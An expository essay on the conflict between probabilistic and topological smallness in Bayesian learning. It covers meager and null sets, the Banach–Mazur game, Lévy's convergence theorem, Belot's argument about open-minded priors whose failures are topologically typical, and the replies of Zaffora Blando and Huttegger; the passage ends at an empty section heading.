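# Learning agents whose failures have probability zero but are topologically typical

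## Two ways for a set of possibilities to be negligible

Many guarantees about learning hold "almost surely": an agent starts with opinions about what it will observe, revises them as observations come in, and provably approaches the truth except on a set of possibilities that has probability zero. Statisticians, philosophers of science and computer scientists have all proved theorems of this form. Topology, the branch of mathematics that studies nearness and limits, has its own definition of a negligible set, which doesn't use probabilities. For some learners, the possibilities on which they fail have probability zero but are typical in the topological sense. Philosophers disagree about whether this should trouble a rational agent, but the mathematics is settled and mostly elementary.

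### Streams, priors and environments

An agent observes an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time. Each such sequence is a *data stream*, and the set of all data streams is *Cantor space*. Two streams are close together when they share a long initial segment. The set of all streams that begin with a given finite string is called a *cylinder*. At any point, the agent knows only that its stream lies in the cylinder given by the bits it has seen so far.

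The agent also has a *prior*, a probability measure on Cantor space. We can specify such a measure by assigning a probability to each finite string, so that the empty string gets 1 and every string gets the sum of the probabilities of its two one-bit extensions. The measure for a fair coin, for instance, assigns 2⁻ⁿ to every string of length n. The agent learns by conditioning. After seeing the string s, it replaces its probability for a hypothesis A with the probability of A and s together, divided by the probability of s. A probability measure can also be the source that generates the bits, in which case it is called an *environment*.

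### Null sets and meager sets

A set of streams is *null* under a measure when the measure gives it probability zero. Under the fair coin, every single stream is null because it lies in a cylinder of probability 2⁻ⁿ for every n. Every countable set of streams is therefore null too. Whether a set is null depends on the measure. Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, gives the example of the set of streams in which the running frequency of 1s tends to one half. This set has probability one under a fair coin but probability zero under a coin that lands 1 a third of the time. A null set can also have many members. *Randomness?* (2019) gives the example of the set of streams that are not algorithmically random, roughly those in which a computable test can detect a pattern. This set is null under the fair coin but has as many members as its complement.

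The topological notion is based on refutation instead. A set is *nowhere dense* if, whatever the agent has observed so far, some further finite run of bits would rule the set out. An example is the set of streams in which the second bit repeats the first, the fourth repeats the third, and so on. There are uncountably many such streams, since each pair can be 00 or 11, but a single pair 01 rules them all out, and one can always still occur.

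A *meager* set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. A *residual* set is the complement of a meager set, and topologists call its members typical. A meager set need not be nowhere dense itself. For example, the set of streams with only finitely many 1s is meager because it is countable and each single stream is nowhere dense. But the set is not nowhere dense, because endless 0s might follow any finite string, so no finite evidence can rule it out.

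Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, motivates the definition by analogy. A countable union of countable sets is countable and a countable union of null sets is null, so it is natural to start with some undeniably small sets and close them under countable unions. The notion would be useless if the whole space were meager, as the space of rational numbers is. The Baire category theorem rules this out for Cantor space by showing that no cylinder is meager, so no set can be both meager and residual.

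A set that is easy to refute need not be improbable. For example, if we cut each stream into blocks of length 2, 3, 4 and so on, the set of streams with no block of all 0s is nowhere dense, because we can extend any finite string by finishing the current block and making the next one all 0s. Yet the set's probability under the fair coin is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)(1 − 1/16)…, or about 0.58.

### The Banach–Mazur game

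A game makes the topological notion easier to picture. According to Oxtoby's *Measure and Category* (1971), Stanisław Mazur invented it around 1928, with intervals of the line as moves. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) describes a version played with bits. Given a set S of streams, Player I writes a non-empty finite string, Player II appends another, and they continue taking turns forever. Player I wins if the resulting stream belongs to S; otherwise Player II wins. Player II can force a win exactly when S is meager.

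One half of this is easy to prove. If S is the union of nowhere dense sets N₁, N₂, N₃ and so on, then on the n-th turn Player II appends a string that rules out Nₙ. Such a string exists whatever Player I has played. Mazur conjectured the other half, and Stefan Banach proved it.

Tel Aviv University's lecture notes *Measure and category* (2013) prove roughly as follows that S is meager if Player II has a winning strategy. We can select opening moves for Player I so that Player II's replies lead into cylinders that do not overlap, and so that any finite string has a continuation inside one of them. We can then do the same within each of those cylinders for the next round, and so on. A stream that passes through a selected cylinder at every round is the outcome of a play in which Player II followed the winning strategy, so it lies outside S. The streams that miss the selected cylinders at a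 given round form a nowhere dense set. There are countably many rounds, so S is meager.

The players' freedom to append strings of any length is essential. Oxtoby points out that the game is entirely different if each may write only one digit per turn. No version of the Banach–Mazur game could pick out the null sets. According to Tel Aviv University's notes, a continuous deformation of the space with a continuous inverse doesn't affect who wins, but it can turn a null set into one with positive probability.

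### A frequency that never settles

In some streams, the running frequency of 1s swings forever between 0 and 1, coming within any given margin of each infinitely often.

These streams form a residual set. If the agent has seen 100 bits, even all 0s, a run of 9,900 ones would bring the frequency of 1s to at least 0.99, and a run of 990,000 zeros after that would bring it down to 0.01 or less. Such swings are always possible, but they take longer runs as the stream grows. For a fixed margin, say 0.01, and a fixed starting time, say the thousandth bit, the set of streams whose frequency never rises above 0.99 after that time is nowhere dense, because any string can be followed by a run of 1s long enough to take the stream out of the set. The set of streams whose frequency never drops below 0.01 after that time is nowhere dense for the same reason, with 0s in place of 1s. Every stream that fails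 to swing belongs to a set of one of these two kinds, for some margin of the form 1/k and some starting time. There are only countably many such sets, so the streams that fail to swing are meager. In the game, Player II forces the swing by appending a long run of 1s on one turn and a much longer run of 0s on the next.

Under the fair coin, the same streams have probability zero. This follows from the strong law of large numbers, the theorem that the frequency of 1s tends to one half with probability one. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) sketches the proof. The probability that a string of length n has more than (1/2 + δ)n ones shrinks exponentially as n grows, so the sum of these probabilities over all n is finite, and the sum over n > N approaches zero as N grows. This second sum is an upper bound on the chance that the frequency exceeds 1/2 + δ at least once after step N. With δ =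 0.1 and N = 1,000, a standard exponential bound puts that chance at most at about one in ten million. If the frequency exceeds 0.6 infinitely often, it does so after every N, so the probability of this is below every such bound and must be zero.

The topological and probabilistic conclusions differ because they treat long runs differently. For topology, it matters only that 9,900 ones in a row could come next. With a fair coin, that run has probability 2⁻⁹⁹⁰⁰, and each later run is vastly less likely.

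Oxtoby sums up the frequency example by saying that the topological analogue of the strong law is false. In a second example from Tel Aviv University's notes, a typical stream repeats its entire past, bit for bit, infinitely often. For a fair coin, the probability that the first n bits are immediately repeated is 2⁻ⁿ. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one the repetition happens only finitely often. Calude, Marcus and Staiger (2003) observe that the algorithmically random streams, which best deserve the name "random", also form a meager set of probability one, and that its meagerness can be proved constructively.

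### Two facts that link the verdicts

Every probability measure on Cantor space, not just the fair coin, gives probability zero to some residual set. Oxtoby presents a very general theorem of this kind for measures that give no single point positive probability. He credits it to Edward Marczewski and Roman Sikorski, whose *Remarks on measure and category* (1949) is about how the two notions are related. In *Measurable Sets of Measures* (1964), Dubins and Freedman state the result for all measures on spaces like Cantor space, in which every point has others arbitrarily close to it.

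Only countably many streams can have positive probability individually, and every cylinder contains uncountably many streams, so we can choose a stream with probability zero from each cylinder. We list the chosen streams as d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on. For any ε > 0, we can put a cylinder with probability below ε/2 around d₁, one with probability below ε/4 around d₂, and so on. Together these cylinders have probability below ε, but any finite string has a continuation inside one of them, so the streams that avoid them all form a nowhere dense set. We repeat this with ε = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The set of streams that fall into the chosen cylinders every time is residual but has probability zero, because its probability is below every ε. Belot takes this to mean that every Bayesian prior contains a strong bias that no evidence can refute.

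The residual set in that argument depends on the measure. If one instead fixes a Borel meager set beforehand, topologically typical measures assign it probability zero. Borel sets are those that one can build from cylinders by countable operations, and they include practically every hypothesis anyone would state. Belot derives this result from a theorem that George Koumoullis published in 1996, and Dubins and Freedman had already proved it for compact metric spaces, such as Cantor space.

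Talking about "typical measures" requires a topology on the measures. Two measures are close when they give nearly the same probabilities to all strings up to some large length. Let N be a nowhere dense set, and take any measure. Each string of length 1,000, say, has a continuation that avoids N, so we can move all of the string's probability onto a single stream that avoids N. The new measure agrees with the old one on every string of up to 1,000 bits and gives N probability zero. With some care about limits, it follows that the set of measures that give N a probability of at least 1/100 is nowhere dense, and the same holds for 1/1,000 and every other positive threshold. The measures that give N positive probability are therefore a countable union of nowhere dense sets, which makes them a meager set. Any meager set of streams is itself contained in a countable union of nowhere dense sets,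 so a typical measure gives it probability zero.

The streams whose frequencies don't swing forever between 0 and 1 are meager, so a typical measure gives them probability zero. The fair coin, every biased coin and every mixture of coins are therefore topologically atypical. Dubins and Freedman also show that typical measures have *full support*, meaning that they give every finite string a positive probability, so they are not dogmatic in any obvious way.

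*An Extension of the Baire Property* (Caruvana and Kallman, 2019) extends the result beyond compact spaces and proves a converse, that any Borel set null under typical measures must be meager. One can thus read "meager" as "null according to most priors", where "most" is again topological rather than probabilistic. Caruvana and Kallman use the topological sense because they see no natural way to put a probability on the space of measures.

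### Lévy's theorem and the meanings of "almost surely"

The standard guarantee for Bayesian learners is Paul Lévy's upward theorem, from 1937. It implies that, for any Borel hypothesis A about the stream, the agent's posterior probability for A tends to 1 if A is true and to 0 if A is false, with probability one under the agent's prior. (The full theorem covers estimates of any quantity with a finite expected size.) The agent's *failure set* for A is the set of streams on which this does not happen.

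The proof relies on the fact that, by the agent's own estimate, finitely many bits nearly settle any hypothesis A. For any ε > 0, there is a hypothesis C that finitely many initial bits decide completely, and that the agent gives a probability of less than ε of differing from A. After seeing those bits, the agent knows whether C is true, so its posterior for A differs from C's truth value (0 or 1) by at most its current probability that A and C differ. That probability starts below ε and stays the same on average as the agent conditions on more bits, so the chance that it ever reaches √ε is at most √ε. With ε = 1/10,000, the agent's posterior for A has a probability of almost 0.99 of coming within 0.01 of the truth and staying there. Letting ε go to zero gives the theorem.

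A simple example shows how this guarantee can coexist with topologically typical failure. An agent is sure that a coin generates the bits, and gives equal probability to the coin being fair and to it landing 1 a third of the time. Its hypothesis is that the limiting frequency of 1s is one half. Each 1 multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by 3/2, and each 0 multiplies them by 3/4. By Lévy's theorem, the agent converges to the truth with probability 1 under its prior. But if the frequency of 1s keeps swinging, it has no limit, so the hypothesis is false, and the agent's odds never settle against it. After the 9,900 ones of the earlier example, the odds are at least 10¹⁷³⁰ to 1 in favor. After the 990,000 zeros, they are overwhelmingly against, and they keep alternating forever. The failure set is null under the prior but residual in Cantor space. Belot used a similar conflict, with a different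 hypothesis, to argue against Bayesianism.

In Lévy's theorem, "almost surely" refers to the agent's own probability. Zaffora Blando stresses that the theorem shows that a coherent agent cannot doubt its own eventual success, but offers no outside assurance of that success. She cites the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who argued in 1984 that such an agent is not entitled to ask whether the real situation might lie in the null set, since the measure is its own degree of belief.

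A guarantee can also hold with probability one under the true environment, which concerns what will happen rather than what the agent expects. Suppose the coin lands 1 with probability 0.45. The two-coin agent then becomes increasingly certain that the limiting frequency is one half, and it is wrong with probability one. This does not contradict Lévy's theorem, because the agent's prior gave no weight to that coin. Statisticians call a prior *consistent* at a hypothesis about the chances if, when that hypothesis is true, the posterior concentrates around it with probability one.

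One can also ask in which environments a learner succeeds. Among coins, the two-coin agent reaches the truth about its hypothesis if the chance of a 1 is exactly one half or below about 0.415, and fails for all the rest. Success in all environments outside a set that the learner's prior treats as null can be a very weak guarantee. In Belot's example, someone starts out certain that a coin has a one-third chance of heads. The prior is consistent at that one hypothesis and at no other, and all the others together have prior probability zero.

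Success in every environment of some class is a far stronger claim, and it is sometimes true. A uniform prior over a coin's possible biases is consistent at every bias, by a 1963 theorem of David Freedman. Even so, after k ones in n bits, an agent with that prior expects a 1 next with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), so its forecasts keep swinging on a stream where the frequency of ones keeps swinging. Such streams have probability zero under every coin but probability one in a topologically typical environment. The agent's estimate of the bias never settles there, although such an environment has no bias to find.

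## Deciding whether a sequence is eventually periodic

Belot's main example concerns the stream itself rather than the chances behind it. An agent watches the bits arrive and has to judge whether the stream is *eventually periodic*, meaning that from some point on it repeats one finite block forever. The eventually periodic streams are the binary expansions of the rational numbers between 0 and 1, such as 010101… for 1/3. A finite opening string and a repeating block determine each such stream, so the set of them, R, is countable.

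Every finite string begins some stream in R, because we can follow it with any block repeated forever. It also begins uncountably many streams outside R, so no finite amount of data can prove or refute that the stream is in R. Belot's argument works for any countable set of streams in which every finite string begins some member, such as the set of eventually constant streams.

An agent succeeds on a stream if, from some point on, the probability it assigns to R is at least one half when the stream is in R and below one half when it is not. This is a low standard, and by Lévy's theorem every agent assigns probability one to meeting it.

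### Open-minded priors

An agent with full support can still have a closed mind about R. If it is sure that a fair coin generates the bits, it gives R probability zero, because R is countable. No data will change this, so the agent fails on exactly the streams in R. Another agent with full support might divide its whole prior among all the members of R. It gives R probability one whatever it sees, so it fails on every stream outside R.

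Belot therefore defines a stronger condition. A prior is *open-minded* about R if, after any finite data, some continuation would bring the agent's probability for R to at least one half and another would bring it below one half. Finite data therefore never permanently settles whether the agent considers R at least as likely as not.

Suppose that after each bit such an agent answers "yes" if its probability for R is at least one half and "no" otherwise. Its answer then changes infinitely often on a residual set of streams. To prove this, let Sₖ be the set of streams on which the answer changes at least k times.

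1. Sₖ is open. If the answer changes k times on some stream, it does so within some finite number of bits, and every stream that shares those bits is also in Sₖ.
2. Sₖ is dense. After any finite string, open-mindedness supplies a continuation that reverses the current answer, then another that reverses it back, and so on. After k reversals, every stream that begins with the resulting string is in Sₖ.
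3. The streams outside Sₖ are therefore nowhere dense, since some further finite run of bits can always put the stream into Sₖ for good.
4. A stream on which the answer changes only finitely often lies outside Sₖ for some k. Such streams belong to a countable union of nowhere dense sets, so they are meager.

The remaining streams form a residual set, and on each of them the agent's answer changes infinitely often. They all belong to the agent's failure set, which has probability zero under the agent's own prior by Lévy's theorem. In the Banach–Mazur game, Player II can produce such a stream by appending, on every turn, a string that makes the agent answer "yes" and then "no".

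Priors that are not open-minded also fail somewhere in every cylinder. For any finite string, if some stream that begins with it makes the agent change its answer infinitely often, the agent fails on that stream. If there is no such stream, some extension of the string must fix the answer permanently, because otherwise we could keep forcing changes and build one. That extension begins both streams in R and streams outside R, so the agent is wrong about one kind or the other. Belot points out that the same reasoning applies to any method that maps finite strings to guesses, Bayesian or not. Only Bayesian agents assign their failures probability zero.

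### A coin mixed with a list

Belot's example of an open-minded prior mixes the two closed-minded ones. The agent gives half of its prior to a fair coin and half to R. It lists the members of R as r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and divides the second half among them in the proportions 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on.

After n bits, the coin's half has shrunk by a factor of 2ⁿ. In the other half, only the members of R that match all n bits remain. If their shares sum to w, the agent's odds on R are w × 2ⁿ to 1.

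We can raise or lower these odds. If the data follow a surviving member rⱼ, then w never drops below rⱼ's share, while 2ⁿ doubles with every bit, so the odds eventually exceed any bound. To lower the odds, we show the opposite of the heaviest survivor's next bit. That survivor's share is nine times the combined share of all later members, so eliminating it cuts w to a tenth or less. The same bit halves the coin's weight, so the odds fall to a fifth or less each time.

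Suppose the data follow r₁ for ten bits and then eliminate the heaviest survivor five times in a row, and that r₆ still matches the data at that point. The data then follow r₆ for ten bits and eliminate the heaviest survivor four more times.

| Bits seen | Latest run of bits | Surviving share w | Probability of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | follows r₁ | at least 0.9 | at least 0.998 |
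| 15 | eliminates five heaviest survivors | at most 10⁻⁵ | at most 0.25 |
| 25 | follows r₆ | at least 9 × 10⁻⁶ | at least 0.996 |
| 29 | eliminates four heaviest survivors | at most 10⁻⁹ | at most 0.35 |

The alternation can go on forever. The order of the list determines how long each run must be. If the first sequence on the list still consistent with the data after 15 bits were r₆₀ instead of r₆, the data might have to match r₆₀ until the 197th bit to bring the probability of R back above one half.

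For this prior, we can also check directly that the failures have probability zero. After n bits, the agent favors R only if w is at least 2⁻ⁿ, which requires an early member of the list to match every bit so far. After 100 bits, it must be one of the first 31 members, and a fair coin produces such a match with probability at most 31/2¹⁰⁰. For general n, the probability is at most (n + 1)/2ⁿ. These bounds have a finite sum, so with probability one under the coin, the agent favors R only finitely often. If the stream is a member of R, its own share survives, so the agent eventually favors R permanently.

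On a failing stream, then, the whole of the past coincides with an early member of the list again and again.

### Belot's charge and two objections

"Orgulity" is an old word for pride. Belot imagines someone choosing a prior and comparing the candidates' failure sets, all of which are infinite and dense, and some of which are residual. This person might reasonably judge one prior well suited to the problem and still think there is some chance that the sequence lies in its failure set. Bayesianism makes this combination incoherent, because adopting the prior means giving its failure set probability zero. Belot concludes that the convergence theorems count against Bayesianism as an account of rationality, since they rule out a reasonable modesty.

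Bayesians can be modest about other problems. If an agent sees only the results of tosses and must say whether the coin is a nickel or a dime, it expects never to find out, because both hypotheses predict the same data. Belot objects that the same agent must be certain of success with R, even though failure there is topologically typical.

The topological size of the failure set is a poor guide to choosing a prior. The agent who is sure of a fair coin fails only on R, which is countable and hence meager. If the agent moves even a millionth of its prior onto the list, it will eventually recognize every eventually periodic stream, but its failure set becomes residual. Ranking priors by the topological size of their failure sets would therefore favor the agent who had decided the question in advance. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, argue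 that the topological conditions behind Belot's criticism are self-defeating. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, respond that Belot never endorsed conditions that strong. His conclusion requires only that a rational agent be permitted some doubt. Some philosophers would permit it by allowing priors that are only finitely additive.

Belot considers two ways to resist. A Bayesian might dismiss the streams in the failure set as skeptical scenarios, like the possibility that all of one's experience is a dream, which deserve probability zero however many there are. Belot replies that these streams are nothing like ordinary skeptical scenarios. Every stream other than the true one eventually conflicts with some observed bit, and the posterior of an agent with full support concentrates ever more tightly around the true stream. One could object that no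 bit ever rules out either answer to the question about R. But the same is true on the streams where the agent succeeds, so it gives no reason to single out the failures.

A Bayesian might instead ban open-minded priors for problems of this kind. Every agent would then have to believe that some finite string could permanently settle the question about R. Belot finds this implausible and gives the example of an astronomer studying Hyperion, a moon of Saturn. She records, second by second, which of two points on Hyperion's surface is closer to Saturn's center, and wants to know whether the record is periodic. She thinks that the motion is probably chaotic but might be periodic. A chaotic record would match periodic ones for long stretches, and a periodic record would likely be very complicated. It seems odd that rationality should require her to name a point after which no further data could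 change her verdict. Belot adds that a ban wouldn't be enough, because all Bayesian forecasters, open-minded or not, are certain that they will be calibrated but fail to be on typical streams.

### Which questions produce the conflict

Zaffora Blando asks for which learning problems success is typical both probabilistically and topologically. Her answer depends on the complexity of the quantity the agent is trying to estimate. A yes/no question, such as the one about R, counts as a quantity with value 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". She takes no side on whether topological size matters to rationality, though she notes that David Freedman used it in statistics in the 1960s.

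The easiest quantities are the *continuous* ones. A quantity f is continuous if, for every stream and every margin of error, some finite number of the stream's bits determines f's value to within that margin. One example is the real number whose binary expansion is the stream, which could represent a temperature measured ever more precisely. Another is whether all of the first 100 patients in a trial recovered.

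An agent with full support learns a continuous quantity f on every stream. Let x be a stream and let ε > 0. By continuity, there is a number m such that f is within ε of f(x) on every stream that shares its first m bits with x. After the agent has seen m or more bits of x, its estimate is a prior-weighted average of f over streams that share those bits, so the estimate is also within ε of f(x). Since ε was arbitrary, the estimates converge to f(x).

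Full support matters here because without it an agent's failure set can contain a whole cylinder, and so not be meager. For example, an agent might be certain that the first bit is 1 and that a fair coin produces the rest. When asked whether the first bit is 0, it starts out sure of the wrong answer on every sequence that starts with 0, and conditioning cannot help because a first bit of 0 has probability zero under its prior.

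The next level consists of quantities of *Baire class 1*, which are limits of continuous quantities. They include questions that finite data can verify, such as whether a 1 ever occurs, or refute, such as whether all the bits are 0. They also include questions that an observer can decide in the limit with at most finitely many changes of mind. For example, to decide whether exactly one 1 occurs, the observer can say "no" at first, switch to "yes" at the first 1, and switch back if there is a second. Zaffora Blando's examples also include the greatest spread that a bounded share price reaches over its entire history.

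For these quantities, success is residual whenever the prior has full support. René-Louis Baire proved that a quantity of class 1 is continuous at a residual set of streams. For each of these streams, finitely many bits are enough to fix the value to within any given margin. The averaging argument above needs continuity only at the stream the agent observes, so it applies to every stream in this set. No prior with full support can therefore be open-minded about a yes/no question of class 1, because its successes and its failures would both have to be residual.

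The question about R is in class 2, the next level up. It is discontinuous at every stream, because any finite string leaves both answers possible. This makes it one of the simplest questions on which an agent with full support can fail typically. But discontinuity alone doesn't make failure typical, because the fair-coin agent answers "no" forever and is right on the residual set of streams outside R.

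### A question that defeats every computable prior

Zaffora Blando also shows that for every computable prior with full support, the agent fails typically on the question of whether the stream is *Martin-Löf random* relative to the prior, which is a question of class 2. A Martin-Löf test is a sequence of sets U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, where Uₙ has prior probability at most 2⁻ⁿ and a program can list the cylinders that make up each set. A stream is random if every test has a set that does not contain it. There is a universal test V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on, and a stream is in all of its sets exactly when the stream is not random.

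The agent assigns probability one to the stream being random. Since every finite string has positive probability, this probability stays at one after any data, so the agent is wrong exactly when the stream is not random.

The random streams are meager. Each lies outside some Vₙ, so it is enough to show that the streams outside any given Vₙ form a nowhere dense set. A program can extend any finite string step by step so that the prior probability of what it has written shrinks toward zero. The resulting stream is computable and has probability zero, so it is not random and must belong to Vₙ. Because Vₙ is a union of cylinders, some finite prefix of the stream guarantees membership. Every finite string can therefore be extended to a longer one whose continuations all lie in Vₙ.

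Similar questions exist at every higher level, and Zaffora Blando infers that the conflict is more widespread than Belot's example might suggest. In these cases, though, the agent is certain of its answer from the start, so the data play no part. Belot's agent is more troubling in one respect, because it responds to the evidence and still fails on topologically typical sequences. The result about randomness shows that the conflict is easy to find, but not that it is as easy to find for agents who keep the question open. Zaffora Blando would give this distinction little weight. She counts full support as a kind of open-mindedness too, since it excludes no finite evidence in advance, and she observes that no prior can be open-minded in Belot's sense about every hypothesis.

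### Streams on which learning is guaranteed

The results so far show how large the success set is for a single quantity, but not which streams belong to it. Using computability theory, we can identify streams on which the agent learns every quantity in some class.

One useful class contains the quantities that a program can compute to any precision from the bits of the stream, except on a set of streams with probability zero. A quantity that is computable on every stream must be continuous, which excludes many ordinary questions. For example, a continuous yes/no question depends on a fixed number of bits, so under the fair coin the probability of "yes" must be a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. The probability that the first 1 falls at an even position is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, or 1/3, so this question is not continuous. A program can still answer it as soon as a 1 appears, and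 runs forever only on the stream of all 0s, which has probability zero.

The agent converges to the truth about every such *almost everywhere computable* quantity if the stream is *Kurtz random*. This means that the stream satisfies every hypothesis of prior probability one that a program can verify from finite data whenever it is true. Because there are only countably many programs, the Kurtz random streams have probability one. If the prior has full support, they are also residual, because each of these hypotheses is then dense as well as open, since any cylinder it missed would have positive probability.

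For quantities of class 1, the relevant streams are the *1-generic* ones. A stream is 1-generic if, for every hypothesis that a program can verify from finite data when it is true, the stream either satisfies the hypothesis or has an initial segment that rules it out. The stream of all 0s is not 1-generic, because it doesn't satisfy the hypothesis that a 1 occurs and none of its initial segments rules it out. Rutger Kuyper and Sebastiaan Terwijn proved in 2014 that every quantity in the effective version of class 1, which adds computability requirements, is continuous at every 1-generic stream. By the averaging argument, any agent with full support, even one whose prior is not computable, learns all of these quantities on every 1-generic stream, provided that their expected size is finite.

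The 1-generic streams form a residual set, and on all of them the frequency of 1s keeps swinging between values near 0 and values near 1. This happens because no finite data can rule out that the frequency will later exceed 0.99 or drop below 0.01, and a program can verify either event when it happens. So an agent that is certain the coin is fair can watch a stream that violates the law of large numbers and still learn every effective class 1 quantity, though it can fail to learn more complex ones.

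The *n-generic* streams satisfy a stricter version of the condition. For n = 2, this version also covers hypotheses that a program could verify only if it were told which programs eventually stop (the halting problem). Larger values of n allow access to the answers to successively harder problems. For every n, the n-generic streams are residual, and they guarantee success for class 1 quantities that are effective relative to the same extra information, but not for class 2 quantities.

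The set of streams on which the agent succeeds changes if we allow quantities that are infinite on some streams. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, consider nonnegative quantities that a program can approximate from below and whose expected value under a computable prior is computable. The streams on which the agent's estimates of every such quantity converge to a finite true value are exactly the *Schnorr random* ones. Schnorr randomness is a somewhat weaker condition than Martin-Löf randomness.

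An example shows why 1-generic streams don't qualify. Suppose the agent estimates how many times the running frequency of 1s is above 0.6. The expected number under a fair coin is finite, because the probability of such a frequency falls exponentially with time. On a stream whose frequency keeps swinging, the number is infinite and the agent's estimates grow without bound. Huttegger and colleagues count this as failure, although the estimates are arguably tracking the truth.

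They also ask how fast the estimates converge. For any Schnorr random stream, a program that reads the stream can compute how many bits are enough for a given accuracy. For some of these streams, a program can compute this without reading the stream, but the streams for which they prove this have probability zero under the fair coin. They leave open whether it holds for the rest. For a wider class of quantities, whose expected values need not be computable, they construct cases in which every stream that guarantees convergence has some quantity with no computable rate of convergence.

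Huttegger and colleagues present their characterization as a partial answer to Belot, who complained that the convergence theorems reveal little about where failure happens. The agent fails on the streams that some effective test marks as atypical relative to the agent's prior. In a later preprint, *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (2025), they use these results to answer several skeptical arguments about the theorems' significance. The characterization makes the failure set less mysterious, but the tests are defined by the agent's own prior, so they can't independently reassure an agent who wonders whether that prior suits the world.

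## Should topological size count against a learner?

Every Bayesian agent gives its own failure set probability zero, so calling that set large requires another standard. Requiring that learners never fail would rule out every method, because none correctly determines for every stream whether it is eventually periodic. One could instead prefer a method that succeeds everywhere a rival does and on other streams too. Belot's *Objectivity and Bias* (2017) shows that every method can be improved on by this standard. Given any method and a stream on which it fails, a new method can give the right answer for that stream while the data match it and copy the old method once they diverge. The new method then succeeds wherever the old one did and on that stream as well. Most pairs of methods can't be ranked this way, since each succeeds on some stream where the other fails.

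In many of these cases, we can compare failure sets by their topological size. The proposal is to count a residual failure set against a learner, or at least against a theory that makes the learner certain of success.

### A standard that depends on nobody's opinions

According to Zaffora Blando, topological size is appealing partly because it is objective. Whether a set is meager doesn't depend on what anyone believes, whereas a prior reflects one agent's opinions. Belot adds that hypothesis spaces usually come with a topology but no natural distance or probability measure.

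Topological size also stays the same under a change of format. Suppose an instrument cuts each stream into the blocks 0, 10 and 11, then replaces 0 with 00, 10 with 01, and 11 with 1. We can recover the original blocks without ambiguity, and a long enough initial segment of either version determines as much as we like of the other. This recoding takes meager sets to meager sets, but it does not preserve fair-coin probabilities. If a fair coin generates the original stream, then with probability one, half of its blocks are 0 in the long run. Half of the blocks in the recoded stream are then 00, but a fair coin produces that block a quarter of the time. The recoding therefore turns a set of probability one into a set of probability zero.

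That is a good argument against judging every learner by the fair-coin measure, but a weaker one against Bayesians. An agent who learns about the new format can carry its prior over to it, and its failure set then still has probability zero.

Belot also cites a long tradition in statistics of distrusting priors that fail at topologically typical hypotheses, including papers by David Freedman from 1963 and 1965 and one by Persi Diaconis and Freedman from 1986. But those hypotheses concern chances. If one of them is true and the prior is inconsistent there, the agent has a positive chance of being led astray. A single failing stream comes with no such chance, so the tradition only partly supports Belot's use of topological typicality.

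Statisticians still use topological size. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) studies models that represent dependencies among variables with a diagram of arrows. A model is faithful if the arrows account for every independence among its variables. When the form of the probabilities is unrestricted, the faithful models are open and dense. This means that a faithful model stays faithful under small enough changes, and an arbitrarily small change can make any unfaithful model faithful.

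### Closeness and credibility

Simon Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), denies that topology should govern belief in this way. In a passage that Zaffora Blando quotes, he describes topology as a theory of closeness and limit points, and probability as a theory of rational degrees of belief. He sees no reason to expect a general principle connecting the two. On this view, an agent who learns that a set is residual has no reason to assign it a higher probability.

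One can reply that closeness in Cantor space is related to evidence, because it takes many observations to tell two close streams apart. That gives someone who studies inquiry a reason to use the usual topology. But Belot mentions an unorthodox topology on the unit interval whose meager sets are exactly the sets of length zero. He also notes that, assuming the continuum hypothesis, some rearrangement of the points of the real line turns the meager sets into the null sets and the null sets into the meager sets. So set theory alone does not favor either notion of smallness.

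Even the usual topology can become uninformative once the agent has some background knowledge. Suppose the agent knows that the frequency of 1s has a limit. For each time N, the streams of this kind whose frequency never again moves more than 0.1 from its value at N form a nowhere dense set within the remaining possibilities. This is because a long run of 0s or 1s could always push the frequency further away before it settles. Every stream whose frequency has a limit belongs to one of these sets for some N, so the whole space of possibilities is meager. Every subset is then both meager and residual, and topological size no longer distinguishes between subsets.

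Belot's attempt at a more realistic example has the same trouble. An agent learns, one at a time, the Fourier coefficients of a smooth periodic function, meaning the sizes of the waves that add up to it, and must judge whether only finitely many are nonzero. Belot proves that no method always succeeds. He also proves that if long enough runs of zero or nonzero coefficients can always change a method's verdict, the method fails on an uncountable, dense set of functions. He hopes, but doesn't prove, that this set is also topologically typical. Under the notion of closeness he adopts, which compares the sizes of the coefficients, it is typical only trivially, because the whole space is meager. The coefficients of a smooth function shrink so fast that the sum of their squares, each multiplied by the square of its frequency, is finite. For each whole number n, the functions whose sum is at most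 n form a nowhere dense set, because adding a faint wave of high enough frequency takes the sum past n, and no small enough further change brings it back. Together these sets cover the space. A stricter notion of closeness, which also compares all of the functions' derivatives, would avoid this trouble, but then the answer depends on a choice of topology that the problem doesn't settle.

Huttegger proposes using a metric Boolean algebra, which leaves out distinctions between events that only infinitely many observations could reveal. To build it, we start with the hypotheses that finite data can decide, and define the distance between two hypotheses as the prior probability that exactly one of them is true. We then add their limits, and treat hypotheses at distance zero as the same.

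Belot's agent puts half of its prior on a fair coin and half on the list of eventually periodic streams, whose shares shrink tenfold at each step. Let R be the hypothesis that the stream is eventually periodic. The hypothesis that the first 12 bits match one of the first three streams on the list is less than 0.001 away from R, because the later streams contribute at most 0.0005 to the distance and accidental matches by the coin contribute at most half of 3/4,096. Longer tests come as close to R as we like. The agent's failure set is at distance zero from the impossible hypothesis, so in this framework failure is not a separate possibility that the agent could be immodest about.

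But the distances come from the agent's own prior, so an agent who is sure the coin is fair cannot distinguish R from the impossible hypothesis either. Someone who already suspects that the prior is too confident will think the framework has merely made that suspicion impossible to state. Huttegger concedes part of this in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022). He writes that some hypotheses may always be beyond the reach of finite investigation, that standard probability theory cannot capture this adequately, and that a nonstandard framework should replace it here.

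### Certainty that frequencies never settle

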